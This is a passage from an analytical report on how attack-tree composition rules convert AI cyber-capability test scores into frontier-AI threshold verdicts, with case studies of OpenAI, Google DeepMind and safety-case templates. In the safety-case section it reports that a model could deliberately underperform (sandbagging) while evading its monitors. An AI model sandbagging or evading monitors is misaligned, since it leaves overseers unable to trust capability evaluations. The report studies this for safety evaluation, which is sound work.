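|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.240 | 0.7 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 (running example) | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.216 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.073 | 0.1 |
| 1, 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

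The arithmetic mean is 0.7 in every row, even for the model that always gets caught.

The rules also differ in how much another step must improve to make up for a loss. Suppose the value for avoiding detection in the running example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 at any other step makes up for it. Under the geometric mean or the product, another step has to improve by a quarter, so Entry would have to rise from 0.6 to 0.75, or higher privileges from 0.8 to 1. Movement between machines can't fully make up for the loss, because it can only rise from 0.9 to 1. Under the minimum, the root value falls to 0.4 and no improvement at another step can raise it.

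For a given number of steps, the geometric mean is a root of the product, so the two allow the same trade-offs between steps and rank models in the same order. But the product never exceeds the success rate of the weakest step, and the geometric mean usually does. If three steps always succeed and the fourth succeeds 10% of the time, the geometric mean is 0.56, although the attack can't succeed more than 10% of the time. The geometric mean is an average success rate per step, like the 96.3% per step that would produce Mythos Preview's result on The Last Ones, so it shouldn't be used as the chance that the attack works.

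According to the OECD, countries with low scores prefer an arithmetic mean to a geometric one, because the geometric mean makes it harder to hide a weak area. An AI developer who wants an uneven model to look safe has the opposite incentive and would choose the product or the minimum. This doesn't make those rules wrong, because an attack fails if any required step fails, but it is a reason to check that the weak step belongs in the tree and that the test gave the model a fair chance.

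In some published cyber scores, a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) ranks AI models with a Cyber Weapon Index, which is the plain average of two scores. One measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in compiled software without seeing the source code, and the other measures how far it gets through a network intrusion by itself. A model scoring 90 and 0 would have the same index as one scoring 45 on both. The average is defensible as a general measure of offensive ability, since finding vulnerabilities is useful to an attacker even if the model does nothing more. But it would be a misleading estimate of how likely a model is to complete an attack, and the intrusion score alone would be a better guide.

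### Changing one leaf at a time

The mean of all five leaves in the running example is 0.62, which is higher than the value for avoiding detection and nearly three times the product. Averaging also counts both ways in, although the attacker needs only one. Without the software exploit, the mean would be 0.7, so giving the attacker an extra option lowers the score. The OECD warns of a related problem in equally weighted composite indices, where a dimension with more indicators gets more weight. Here Entry gets two fifths of the weight because it has two of the five leaves.

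Each row of the next table changes one leaf and keeps the others at their original values. The product and minimum columns use the maximum at Entry.

| Change | Mean of five leaves | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.216 | 0.5 |
| Software exploit from 0.3 to 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.216 | 0.5 |
| Software exploit from 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.324 | 0.5 |
| Phishing from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.324 | 0.5 |
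| Higher privileges from 0.8 to 1 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| Movement from 0.9 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Avoiding detection from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.302 | 0.6 |
| Avoiding detection from 0.5 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.432 | 0.6 |

The exploit, like the stolen password earlier, affects the product only when it is the best way in. Raising its success rate from 0.3 to 0.55 is a large gain in skill but changes only the mean. Raising it to 0.9 increases the product by half, but the minimum stays at 0.5 because the attacker is still as likely to be caught as before.

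The smaller gain does matter for an attacker who can try both ways in. It raises Entry from 0.72 to 0.82 and the root value from 0.259 to 0.295 under the rule for independent alternatives.

Improving a step raises the minimum only if that step is the weakest, and only until another step becomes the weakest. Raising the value for avoiding detection from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the root value by 0.1, but further improvement has no effect because Entry, at 0.6, is then the limit. If two steps tied for lowest at 0.5, raising either one to 1 would double the product but leave the minimum unchanged.

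### Leaf importance and the bottleneck

Reliability engineers have a standard way to measure how much each component matters to a system, and it works for the leaves of an attack tree too. Birnbaum importance, which Zygmunt Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the rate at which the result changes when one component's value changes and the others stay fixed. With independent components, Rausand, in *Component Importance*, gives an equivalent formula, which for an attack tree becomes

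importance = root value with the leaf at 1 − root value with the leaf at 0.

For avoiding detection, the difference is 0.432 − 0 = 0.432, so increasing that leaf's value by 0.01 would raise the root value by about 0.004.

The table gives this marginal effect for each leaf under both rules. The last column gives what Rausand calls the improvement potential, which is how much the root value would rise if the leaf became perfect.

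| Leaf | Value | Marginal effect, product | Marginal effect, minimum | Gain from a perfect leaf, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.144 |
| Software exploit | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.144 |
| Higher privileges | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.054 |
| Movement | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Avoiding detection | 0.5 | 0.432 | 1 | 0.216 |

Avoiding detection is the bottleneck because it has the largest marginal effect under both rules. With the product rule, a required step's marginal effect is the product of the other steps' values, so it is largest for the step with the lowest value. In the reliability lecture notes *TPK4120*, Vatn (2021) compares this to the saying that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. Among alternatives, improving the best one helps most, which is why phishing has a marginal effect of 0.36 and the exploit has none.

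The marginal effect can mislead. A small improvement to the exploit adds nothing to the root value, but a perfect exploit would add as much as perfect phishing. Subtracting the root value with the exploit at 0 from the root value with it at 1 gives an importance of 0.36 − 0.216 = 0.144, whereas the marginal effect is zero. The two definitions of importance agree only when the root value changes linearly with the leaf's value. Under the maximum, the root value stays flat until the exploit reaches 0.6 and then rises. An analyst who uses the maximum should therefore report the gain from a perfect leaf as well as the marginal effect.

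Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, mention as another possible weakness that Birnbaum importance ignores the component's own probability. It also ignores how likely that probability is to change. Rausand's remedy is to replace the perfect component in the calculation with the best one realistically available. Suppose evaluators expect the next AI model to reach 0.6 at avoiding detection and 0.9 at software exploits. The product would gain 0.043 from the better stealth and 0.108 from the better exploits, so the exploit leaf would deserve more attention even though it isn't the bottleneck today.

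When the root value is the product of the values of the required steps, a 10% proportional improvement at any step raises the root value by 10%. Anterola and colleagues expect help from AI to be especially consequential at two bottleneck phases, movement between machines and getting stolen data out, because its effect multiplies through the chain. But in a product, the same proportional gain at any other phase would have the same effect. A bottleneck differs in having more room to improve. A step at 0.9 can gain at most 11%, while a step at 0.5 can double.

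Birnbaum's measure assumes independence, and Rausand warns that its definition doesn't work when components share a common cause of failure. Attack steps often share one. The product and minimum columns correspond to the extremes of independence and perfect positive dependence, so a leaf that ranks first in both is probably a real bottleneck.

The ranking also helps an evaluator allocate a limited testing budget. Rausand recommends starting with rough estimates, calculating each component's importance, and then collecting good data mainly for the components that matter. If the exploit's 0.3 came from ten runs, its 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.65 would put the product between 0.216 and 0.234. For avoiding detection, the range was much wider, from 0.08 to 0.35, so another hundred runs would be much more useful there than on the exploit.

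### When someone else supplies the weak step

A root value of 0.216 describes a model working alone. A criminal who uses the model can do the weak step personally, hire someone, or use another tool. In the tree, this turns the leaf into an OR node:

- Avoiding detection (OR)
  - The model alone: 0.5
  - A human operator: 0.8

Taking the maximum at this node raises the value for avoiding detection to 0.8. The product becomes 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.346, and the minimum rises to 0.6, the value of Entry. So under the minimum, a strong step can't make up for a weak one, but a strong option can make up for a weak one within the same step. A model's weakest skill therefore limits an attack only if nobody else can supply that skill.

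The human and the model can be much more dangerous together than either is alone. The operator's other values here are invented, like those of the model:

| Attacker | Entry | Higher privileges | Movement | Avoiding detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.216 |
| Operator alone | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.048 |
| Better of the two at each step | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.346 |

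The model multiplies this operator's chance of success by about seven. Murray and colleagues use the same idea when they ask how much AI raises a human attacker's success rate, since a step where AI doesn't help keeps its human rate. They argue that considering separately measured capabilities one at a time ignores such interactions.

Taking the better value at each step assumes that the person and the model can hand work to each other without loss. If the handover slowed the model so much that the value for movement fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the root value would be 0.192, which is lower than the model's value alone.

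It also assumes that the attacker knows whether the human or the AI is better at each step. Suppose the AI avoids detection 50% of the time and a novice only 20%, but the novice insists on taking over in half of the attacks. The value for that step becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35, and the root value falls to 0.151. There is some evidence that inexperienced people add little. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which participants generally struggled even with AI assistance and almost never succeeded at the harder challenges. This appears to be the trial in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Sperisen and colleagues found that by April 2026, AI agents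 had put offensive cyber abilities within reach of many more people, including those without special expertise. When a novice uses such an agent, the agent is likely to be the stronger child of most OR nodes.

More capable attackers already combine their own work with AI's. Anthropic analysed 832 cases of misuse of its models and found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. This fits the idea that people use AI for the steps they find hard, although the AI may not have succeeded at those steps.

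The other tool may be a second AI model. Booz Allen found that some models refuse to carry out attacks but will still look for vulnerabilities, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, can run on a user's own computer and carry out attacks without monitoring by its provider. Suppose one model finds vulnerabilities with a success rate of 0.9 but won't attack, and another has success rates of 0.3 at finding them and 0.7 at attacking. Multiplying each model's two rates gives 0 and 0.21, but an attacker who uses the first to find vulnerabilities and the second to attack gets 0.63. An evaluator who calculates a root value for each model and takes the highest would report 0.21.

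### Costs add up

Attack trees can also use costs, which allow much more substitution between skills than success rates do. As in Schneier's safe example, an AND node costs the sum of its children, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child. Suppose an attacker can get in by phishing for $4,000 or with a software exploit for $10,000, and must then gain higher privileges for $3,000, move through the network for $2,000 and avoid detection for $11,000. The cheapest attack uses phishing and costs $20,000.

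If AI cuts the cost of phishing by $3,000 while better monitoring makes avoiding detection $3,000 more expensive, the total stays at $20,000. Savings at one required step offset added costs at another dollar for dollar, as in an arithmetic mean. As before, only the cheaper way in counts toward the total. Halving the price of the exploit to $5,000 therefore changes nothing, but cutting it to $1,000 makes it cheaper than phishing and reduces the total to $17,000. If every step except avoiding detection became free, the attack would still cost $11,000.

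In the framework of Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, an attack takes the sum of its steps' times if the attacker does them one after another, and the time of the longest step if they run in parallel. An attack requires the skill level of its most demanding step. Being good at the easy steps doesn't help an attacker who can't do the hardest one, so this rule allows no more substitution between steps than taking the minimum does.

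An impossible step has an infinite cost, which savings on other steps cannot offset. If the attacker can hire a person to do the step, its cost is whatever that person charges. A cost analysis therefore needs no special treatment for steps done by people, provided the analyst includes hired help among the alternatives.

If an attack costs $1,000 per attempt and succeeds 21.6% of the time, an attacker who keeps trying on similar targets pays about $1,000 / 0.216 ≈ $4,630 per success. The human operator raises the success rate by a factor of 1.6, so hiring one lowers the cost per success if it adds less than $600 to each attempt. An attacker with one particular target may pay far more for an operator, since failure could alert the victim.

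The cost of an attack is hard to know. In *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*, Meland, Sindre and Haga (2020) divide an attack into seven phases and list the resources each phase requires. For each resource, they give alternative ways of getting it, each with a cost range and a confidence rating. The total cost ranges from the sum of the cheapest alternatives to the sum of the most expensive ones. An attacker trying to save money would pay less than the upper end, but Meland, Sindre and Haga argue that a more expensive attack may be stealthier and so appeal to a more cautious offender. They multiply the confidence ratings, so total confidence falls as resources are added. For example, twenty resources with an average confidence of 0.9 give a total confidence of only 0.12. When eight security professionals tried the tool, one noted that making a single resource unavailable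 stops the whole attack. This is because removing every alternative for a resource makes the total cost infinite, whereas raising its price only increases the total.

### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

In its 2025 evaluation framework, Google DeepMind used costs to find bottlenecks in attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main risk from advanced AI in cybersecurity is a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on expertise. They propose tracking these costs as economists track inflation, using a "basket" of typical attacks instead of groceries.

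To choose the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, along with records of other incidents. They picked seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communications), SQL injection and cross-site scripting (both attacks on websites), and zero-day attacks (using flaws unknown to the software's maker). Each type follows a chain of seven phases.

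To check which phases are bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google what it would take to repeat thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, such as Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert estimated the days of work and direct expenses for each phase of two attacks, assuming that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. Seven attacks had two estimators, who could revise their figures after seeing each other's reasoning. For the other six, a second expert commented on the estimates. The researchers then converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

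| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control (directing compromised machines) | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
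| Actions on objectives (what the attack was for) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are presumably averages over all thirteen attacks, including those where a given phase wasn't a bottleneck. The dollar figures depend heavily on individual cases. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of the actions-on-objectives phase falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and its share from 17.6% to 11%.

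Because the costs of the phases add up, these shares limit how much AI could save by improving a single phase. If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, the attacks would become about 36% cheaper on average. Making reconnaissance free as well would bring the saving to 55%. For an expert team, costs would fall drastically only if most of the expensive phases became cheaper.

The change could be much larger for a less skilled attacker, but the survey can't measure this because it assumes a competent Google employee. Someone who can't write malicious software, or hire anyone who can, faces an infinite cost at that phase. A model that could write it even occasionally would make that cost finite.

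The 10% rule's results depend on how finely the analyst divides the attack. If seven phases each took an equal share of the cost, about 14%, all of them would be bottlenecks. A phase that takes 18% of the cost would stop being one if the analyst split it into two halves of 9%. The rule also doesn't account for a step's effect on the attack's success, which Birnbaum importance measures. A low-cost step that usually fails can be a bottleneck by Birnbaum's measure while taking less than 10% of the cost.

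Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges covering the bottleneck skills. The model's success rates were 40% for operational security (mainly avoiding discovery and attribution), 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did best at operational security because those tasks depended less on long sequences of exact commands.

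They didn't combine the four rates into one success rate, but doing so shows how much the result depends on the rule used when a model's skills are uneven. The arithmetic mean is 22%, the geometric mean 17%, the minimum 6% and the product about 0.08%. None of these is a reliable estimate of how often the model would complete an attack, since the tasks varied in difficulty and not every attack needs all four skills.

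## Reading a threshold verdict off the result

To reach a threshold verdict, an analyst works out the root value and compares it with a cut-off chosen by the company. A model whose root value reaches the cut-off gets stronger safeguards. The same model can reach the cut-off or fall short of it, depending on the composition rule and how much testing the leaf values are based on.

### A cut-off depends on its rule

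If the cut-off is 0.3, the running example is below it with the product (0.216) but above it with the minimum (0.5) or the mean of the five leaves (0.62). The cut-off alone therefore doesn't determine whether this model needs safeguards.

The product and minimum rules can rank models differently, so giving each rule its own cut-off wouldn't make their verdicts agree. Take an attack with four required steps. Model A succeeds 70% of the time at every step, so its product is 0.24 and its minimum is 0.7. Model B always succeeds at three steps and succeeds 30% of the time at the fourth, so its product and minimum are both 0.3. A product cut-off of 0.3 would require safeguards only for B, while a minimum cut-off of 0.5 would require them only for A.

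The skill needed to reach the same score also depends on the combination rule. A model that is equally good at all four steps needs a 74% success rate at each to reach 0.3 with the product, but only 30% with the minimum. If the steps are independent, a model with a 30% success rate at each would complete the whole attack less than 1% of the time.

A useful cut-off also specifies the kind of target and the number of attempts. If 0.216 is the chance of taking over one network, an attacker who tries ten similar networks has a 91% chance of taking over at least one, provided the outcomes are independent. A cut-off of 0.3 per attempt might be reasonable for a single important target but far too high when criminals attack hundreds of companies.

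### Uncertainty about the root value

If the 0.5 for avoiding detection came from ten runs, its interval would be 0.19 to 0.81, and the product would give a root value between 0.08 and 0.35. The cut-off of 0.3 lies inside that range, so the verdict is undecided. The product reaches 0.3 only if the model avoids detection at least 69% of the time, and that rate is within the interval for ten runs.

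The next table compares ten runs with a hundred, treating the other leaf values as exact. Under the minimum, Entry caps the root value at 0.6.

| Successes at avoiding detection | Product | Verdict at 0.3 | Minimum | Verdict at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10 | 0.08 to 0.35 | Undecided | 0.19 to 0.6 | Undecided |
| 50 in 100 | 0.17 to 0.26 | Not reached | 0.40 to 0.6 | Reached |

More testing settles the verdict under each rule, but the two rules then give opposite verdicts, so the analyst has to choose between them by asking what the leaf values measure. Under the mean, the test hardly affects the verdict, because the mean of the five leaves would be 0.52 even if the model always got caught.

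The other leaves are uncertain too. If phishing, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines also had only ten runs each, multiplying the four lower limits together and the four upper limits together would give a range of 0.01 to 0.69. That range is too wide, because the four success rates are unlikely to all be near their lower limits or all near their upper limits. The analyst can instead randomly draw a success rate for each leaf that is plausible given its test record, multiply the four, and repeat this many times. If every success rate was equally plausible before testing and the steps are independent, the root value averages 0.18 and reaches 0.3 in roughly 8% of the draws.

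Whether an 8% chance of being above the threshold should trigger safeguards is a policy question, and the company needs to answer it before seeing the results. A developer who wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to run more tests if an undecided result counts as reaching the threshold, and very few if it doesn't.

OpenAI treats a threshold as reached when the evidence is inconclusive, at least for cyber capabilities. In February 2026 it placed the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex at its High cyber level. It had no definitive evidence that the model belonged there but couldn't rule it out, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model.

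### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A model that completes every step of one route against a realistic target has shown that it can carry out the attack, even if it fails on other routes. Showing that a model can't carry out the attack is harder, because the model has to fail at a required step on every route, including routes the analyst never thought of.

The tree shows which failures support a claim of inability. A model must fail at every child of an OR node to be unable to reach it, but failing at any one child of an AND node is enough. In the running example, a model that always got caught could not take over the network however it got in. Failing at phishing blocks one of the two minimal attacks. Failing at both phishing and the software exploit blocks every attack in the tree, but an attacker could still get in with a stolen password, which the tree omits.

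A route missing from the tree therefore undermines a claim that the model can't succeed, but doesn't affect a claim that it can. When the evidence consists of separate skill scores, a missing required step has the opposite effect, because a model with high scores at every listed step might fail at one that nobody listed. Running the whole attack avoids this problem, since the model has to get past the unlisted step as well.

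Failures are also weaker evidence than successes because a test can miss what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's evaluations as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. Refusals are especially hard to interpret because a model may be able to do a task it declines. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes. On one biology test, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the expert baseline of 80%.

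### The 2024 template for an inability argument

Developers can present this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Safety cases are common in nuclear energy and aviation. Earlier work on AI had named inability, meaning that a system lacks the capability to cause the harm, as one possible argument for safety. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024), by researchers at GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), worked out this argument in detail for cyber risk.

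The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into smaller claims until each one is specific enough to test. In its example, the worry is that a model could help someone without technical skills find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer chooses one set of capture-the-flag tasks for finding flaws and another for exploiting them, then measures how well people of different skill levels do on each set without the model. The argument succeeds if the model can't raise the unskilled person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above.

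If an attack needs two skills, a model's failure at one would be enough to block it. But an attacker could get the missing skill from another person or model, so a cautious developer would want to show that the model fails at both.

Each time the template divides a claim, a side-claim states that the parts cover everything. Some side-claims need evidence, such as expert review of the chosen attack scenarios. Others remain assumptions, including the claim that the template covers every reason a test might understate a model's abilities. Goemans and colleagues divide all attacks into conventional and novel ones. This division is complete by definition, but nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the claim about them rests on monitoring after release and on the developer's readiness to respond.

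To keep the list of scenarios short, the template recommends testing at least the easiest ones, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to be dangerous in other scenarios. This works if tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the model. But AI skills are often uneven, and a model could find a flaw that an expert misses while failing at a task that an apprentice can do.

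Goemans and colleagues list several ways in which the argument could fail:

- Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on.
- Scores on separate sets of tasks might miss what the skills can do in combination.
- Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer can't test for them.
- The model might deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging.

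In 2024 they considered sandbagging hypothetical and very unlikely in the models of the time. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that, in tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without them noticing.

The template also treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning each claim a probability and carrying these through the argument, much as an analyst carries leaf values up a tree. If an inability argument needs five claims to hold and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five hold is 77% assuming the claims are independent, and could be as low as 75% if they are not. Goemans and colleagues still chose a qualitative risk threshold because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably.

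OpenAI's later verdicts follow the same logic without the full structure. The company "rules out" a level when a model fails a suitable test, and adds safeguards when it can no longer rule the level out. Once a model reaches the level, OpenAI can't argue that the model lacks the capability, so the case for safety has to rest on the safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

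### The companies' thresholds as trees

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm. For cyber risk, it defines a High and a Critical level, and each definition contains an OR. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The word "including" suggests that there may be other ways to reach High, so the OR node may have more children than the two listed.

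The Critical level is easier to draw:

- Critical cyber capability (OR)
  - Exploits (AND)
    - Identify previously unknown flaws
    - Develop working exploits for them
  - Attacks (AND)
    - Devise a novel attack strategy from a high-level goal
    - Execute it from start to finish against hardened targets

The exploits branch also requires the model to produce exploits of all severity levels, in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention. Reliability engineers would represent "many" with a node that requires at least a certain number of its children to succeed, since neither AND nor OR fits. The result depends heavily on that number, which OpenAI's definition doesn't specify. Suppose a model has an independent 30% chance of breaking into each of ten systems. It breaks into at least one 97% of the time, at least three 62% of the time, at least five 15% of the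 time, and all ten almost never.

Google DeepMind's threshold, in the September 2025 version of its framework as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, applies when a model provides enough help with high-impact cyberattacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the number of attacks times the chance of success times the damage per success, and the attack tree's root value gives only the chance of success.

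In the earlier example of a human operator, working with the model raised the chance of success from 0.048 to 0.346. With 100 attacks a year and $1 million of damage per success, the added harm would be about $30 million a year. If the model also let the operator launch 500 attacks a year, the added harm would be about $168 million, even though the root value would still be 0.346. Harm from different types of attack also adds up, so counting only the largest contribution would understate the total. High volume can therefore make up for a low success rate, but not under either branch of OpenAI's Critical level.

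Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, although both describe roughly the same danger. When they compared the frameworks in July 2026, neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

Anthropic had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy named sophisticated destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still runs cyber evaluations, but it has not committed in advance to particular safeguards for any result. An Anthropic model can therefore have a root value but no threshold verdict under the company's policy.

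OpenAI's wording may change too. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company would revise the framework to bring together its training and deployment safeguards and better reflect future models. The two conditions for Critical still applied when OpenAI released Astra the following month.

### How OpenAI's tests combine into a verdict

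None of these definitions can be tested directly, so a company needs a rule for turning test scores into a level. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the rule OpenAI used for High. OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack towards a goal, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. The company matched each skill to a test and set a threshold for each.

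A model had to do very well on all three evaluations to count as High, so the rule is an AND node whose children either pass or fail. Taking the minimum of the three pass/fail results gives the same answer. In December 2025 this rule kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High. It was OpenAI's best model at that point on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, but it fell short on CVE-Bench, a set of real web application flaws that OpenAI used to measure consistency.

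Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three thresholds. OpenAI had described strong results on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the tests lacked active defenders and other features of real networks. Passing them therefore didn't prove that the model was at High, but with no failed skill, OpenAI could no longer rule it out and applied the safeguards. Under a precautionary policy like this, passing every necessary test is in practice enough to trigger safeguards.

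GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on CVE-Bench and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 tasks and three runs of each, the difference is about three successes in 102 runs, which could easily be luck. GPT-5.3-Codex also did better on the test of whole attacks, passing 80% of the simulated scenarios against 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.2-Codex had passed 73% in December, before OpenAI added four new scenarios that it failed, so a fixed cut-off on the pass rate would have become harder to reach between the two reports.

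The 80% pass rate can't serve as a leaf value either, because OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 10% chance of success per trial would pass 81% of the time.

The rule has a more serious weakness. Under the definition of High, automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws is enough, but in the tests a model also had to automate whole attacks. OpenAI justified this by saying that past incidents of either type had required all three skills. The attackers in those incidents presumably had every skill they needed among them, so this doesn't show that one model must have them all. A criminal group could take exploits from a model that is very poor at running an attack and do the rest itself.

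OpenAI combines its biology tests differently. Astra was above the indicative threshold on three of four tests for the High biological level and below it on the fourth, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. Under the rule that kept GPT-5.2-Codex below the High cyber level, one failure out of four would have ruled the level out. The difference may be justified, since the four biology tests partly measure the same kind of laboratory knowledge. Still, a reader couldn't predict either verdict from the scores and thresholds alone.

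### How OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The main new evidence was an open-ended test in which the model spent days looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol found promising flaws and could partly exploit some of them, but never produced a complete working exploit. It mainly struggled to judge which leads deserved more effort and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use.

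Sol had thus failed at a required step on the exploits branch. The evidence on the attacks branch was less direct, because the test designed to rule out Critical concerned exploits. OpenAI reported that Sol could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, and Irregular found that it still struggled to coordinate attacks. OpenAI extended the verdict to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they did worse than Sol on related tests. This assumes that a model weaker on those tests isn't stronger at any step that matters.

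On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after further tests, *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model did meet the threshold and was the first model to do so. These two conclusions match the "undecided" and "reached" verdicts in the earlier table, but OpenAI based them on expert judgement and several tests and didn't calculate a root value.

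The strongest evidence came from two long experiments in which OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas or guidance. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself. In one experiment, it found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In the other experiment, it found a new flaw in a hardened operating system and used it to gain full control from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

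Benchmarks supported the verdict but were less conclusive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but in one task it failed to exploit the supplied flaw and succeeded by recalling a different, publicly known one. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol and used two previously unreported flaws.

OpenAI's explanation of the verdict closely follows the exploits branch. It describes a model that can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Under an OR, meeting that branch is enough, so the company didn't need to show that Astra could also devise and execute a novel attack.

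Other rules would have given different verdicts, as numbers from Irregular's separate skill tests can illustrate. Astra's average success rates were 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, 100% for simulated network attacks and 52% for evading detection, while Sol's were 91%, 98% and 56%.

| Rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR of the two branches | Neither branch shown | Exploits branch shown | Critical |
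| Minimum of the three skills | 0.56 | 0.52 | Not Critical if Sol isn't |
| Average of the three skills | 0.82 | 0.84 | Critical, and Sol not, only with a cut-off between 0.82 and 0.84 |

If the verdict uses the minimum score, no cut-off could put Astra at Critical and leave Sol below it, because Astra's weakest score is four points lower than Sol's. That difference may be chance, but even if the two were tied, the minimum would show no progress. The average rises by only about two points, because Sol was already close to the maximum on the two skills that improved. Neither figure reflects the change that mattered to OpenAI, from partial exploits to complete ones against real, protected software.

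The minimum is still a reasonable rule here. Anyone attacking a hardened network has to avoid detection or act before the defenders can respond, so evasion belongs under the attacks branch, and a model that gets caught about half the time is limited there. But evasion doesn't belong under the exploits branch, because the definition doesn't require it. Someone who gets a working exploit from Astra can use it many times, with their own methods of staying hidden.

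The OR reading is also open to doubt, because Astra may not have satisfied every condition on the exploits branch. That branch requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's two supervised experiments covered only one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests added successes against other browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether these results meet the requirement depends on how much protection a system needs to count as hardened. A stricter reader could have stayed at "cannot rule out", though under OpenAI's precautionary approach that would still have meant treating Astra as if it were Critical.

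## Checking the estimate against full attack tests

OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra without calculating a root value. An analyst who has calculated one can check it against an end-to-end result if both cover the same attack on the same kind of target. Few published evaluations meet that condition, because the skill scores usually come from one set of tasks and the full attack from another. A gap between the estimate and the result may therefore be due as much to the difference in tasks as to the composition rule.

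### A sevenfold gap

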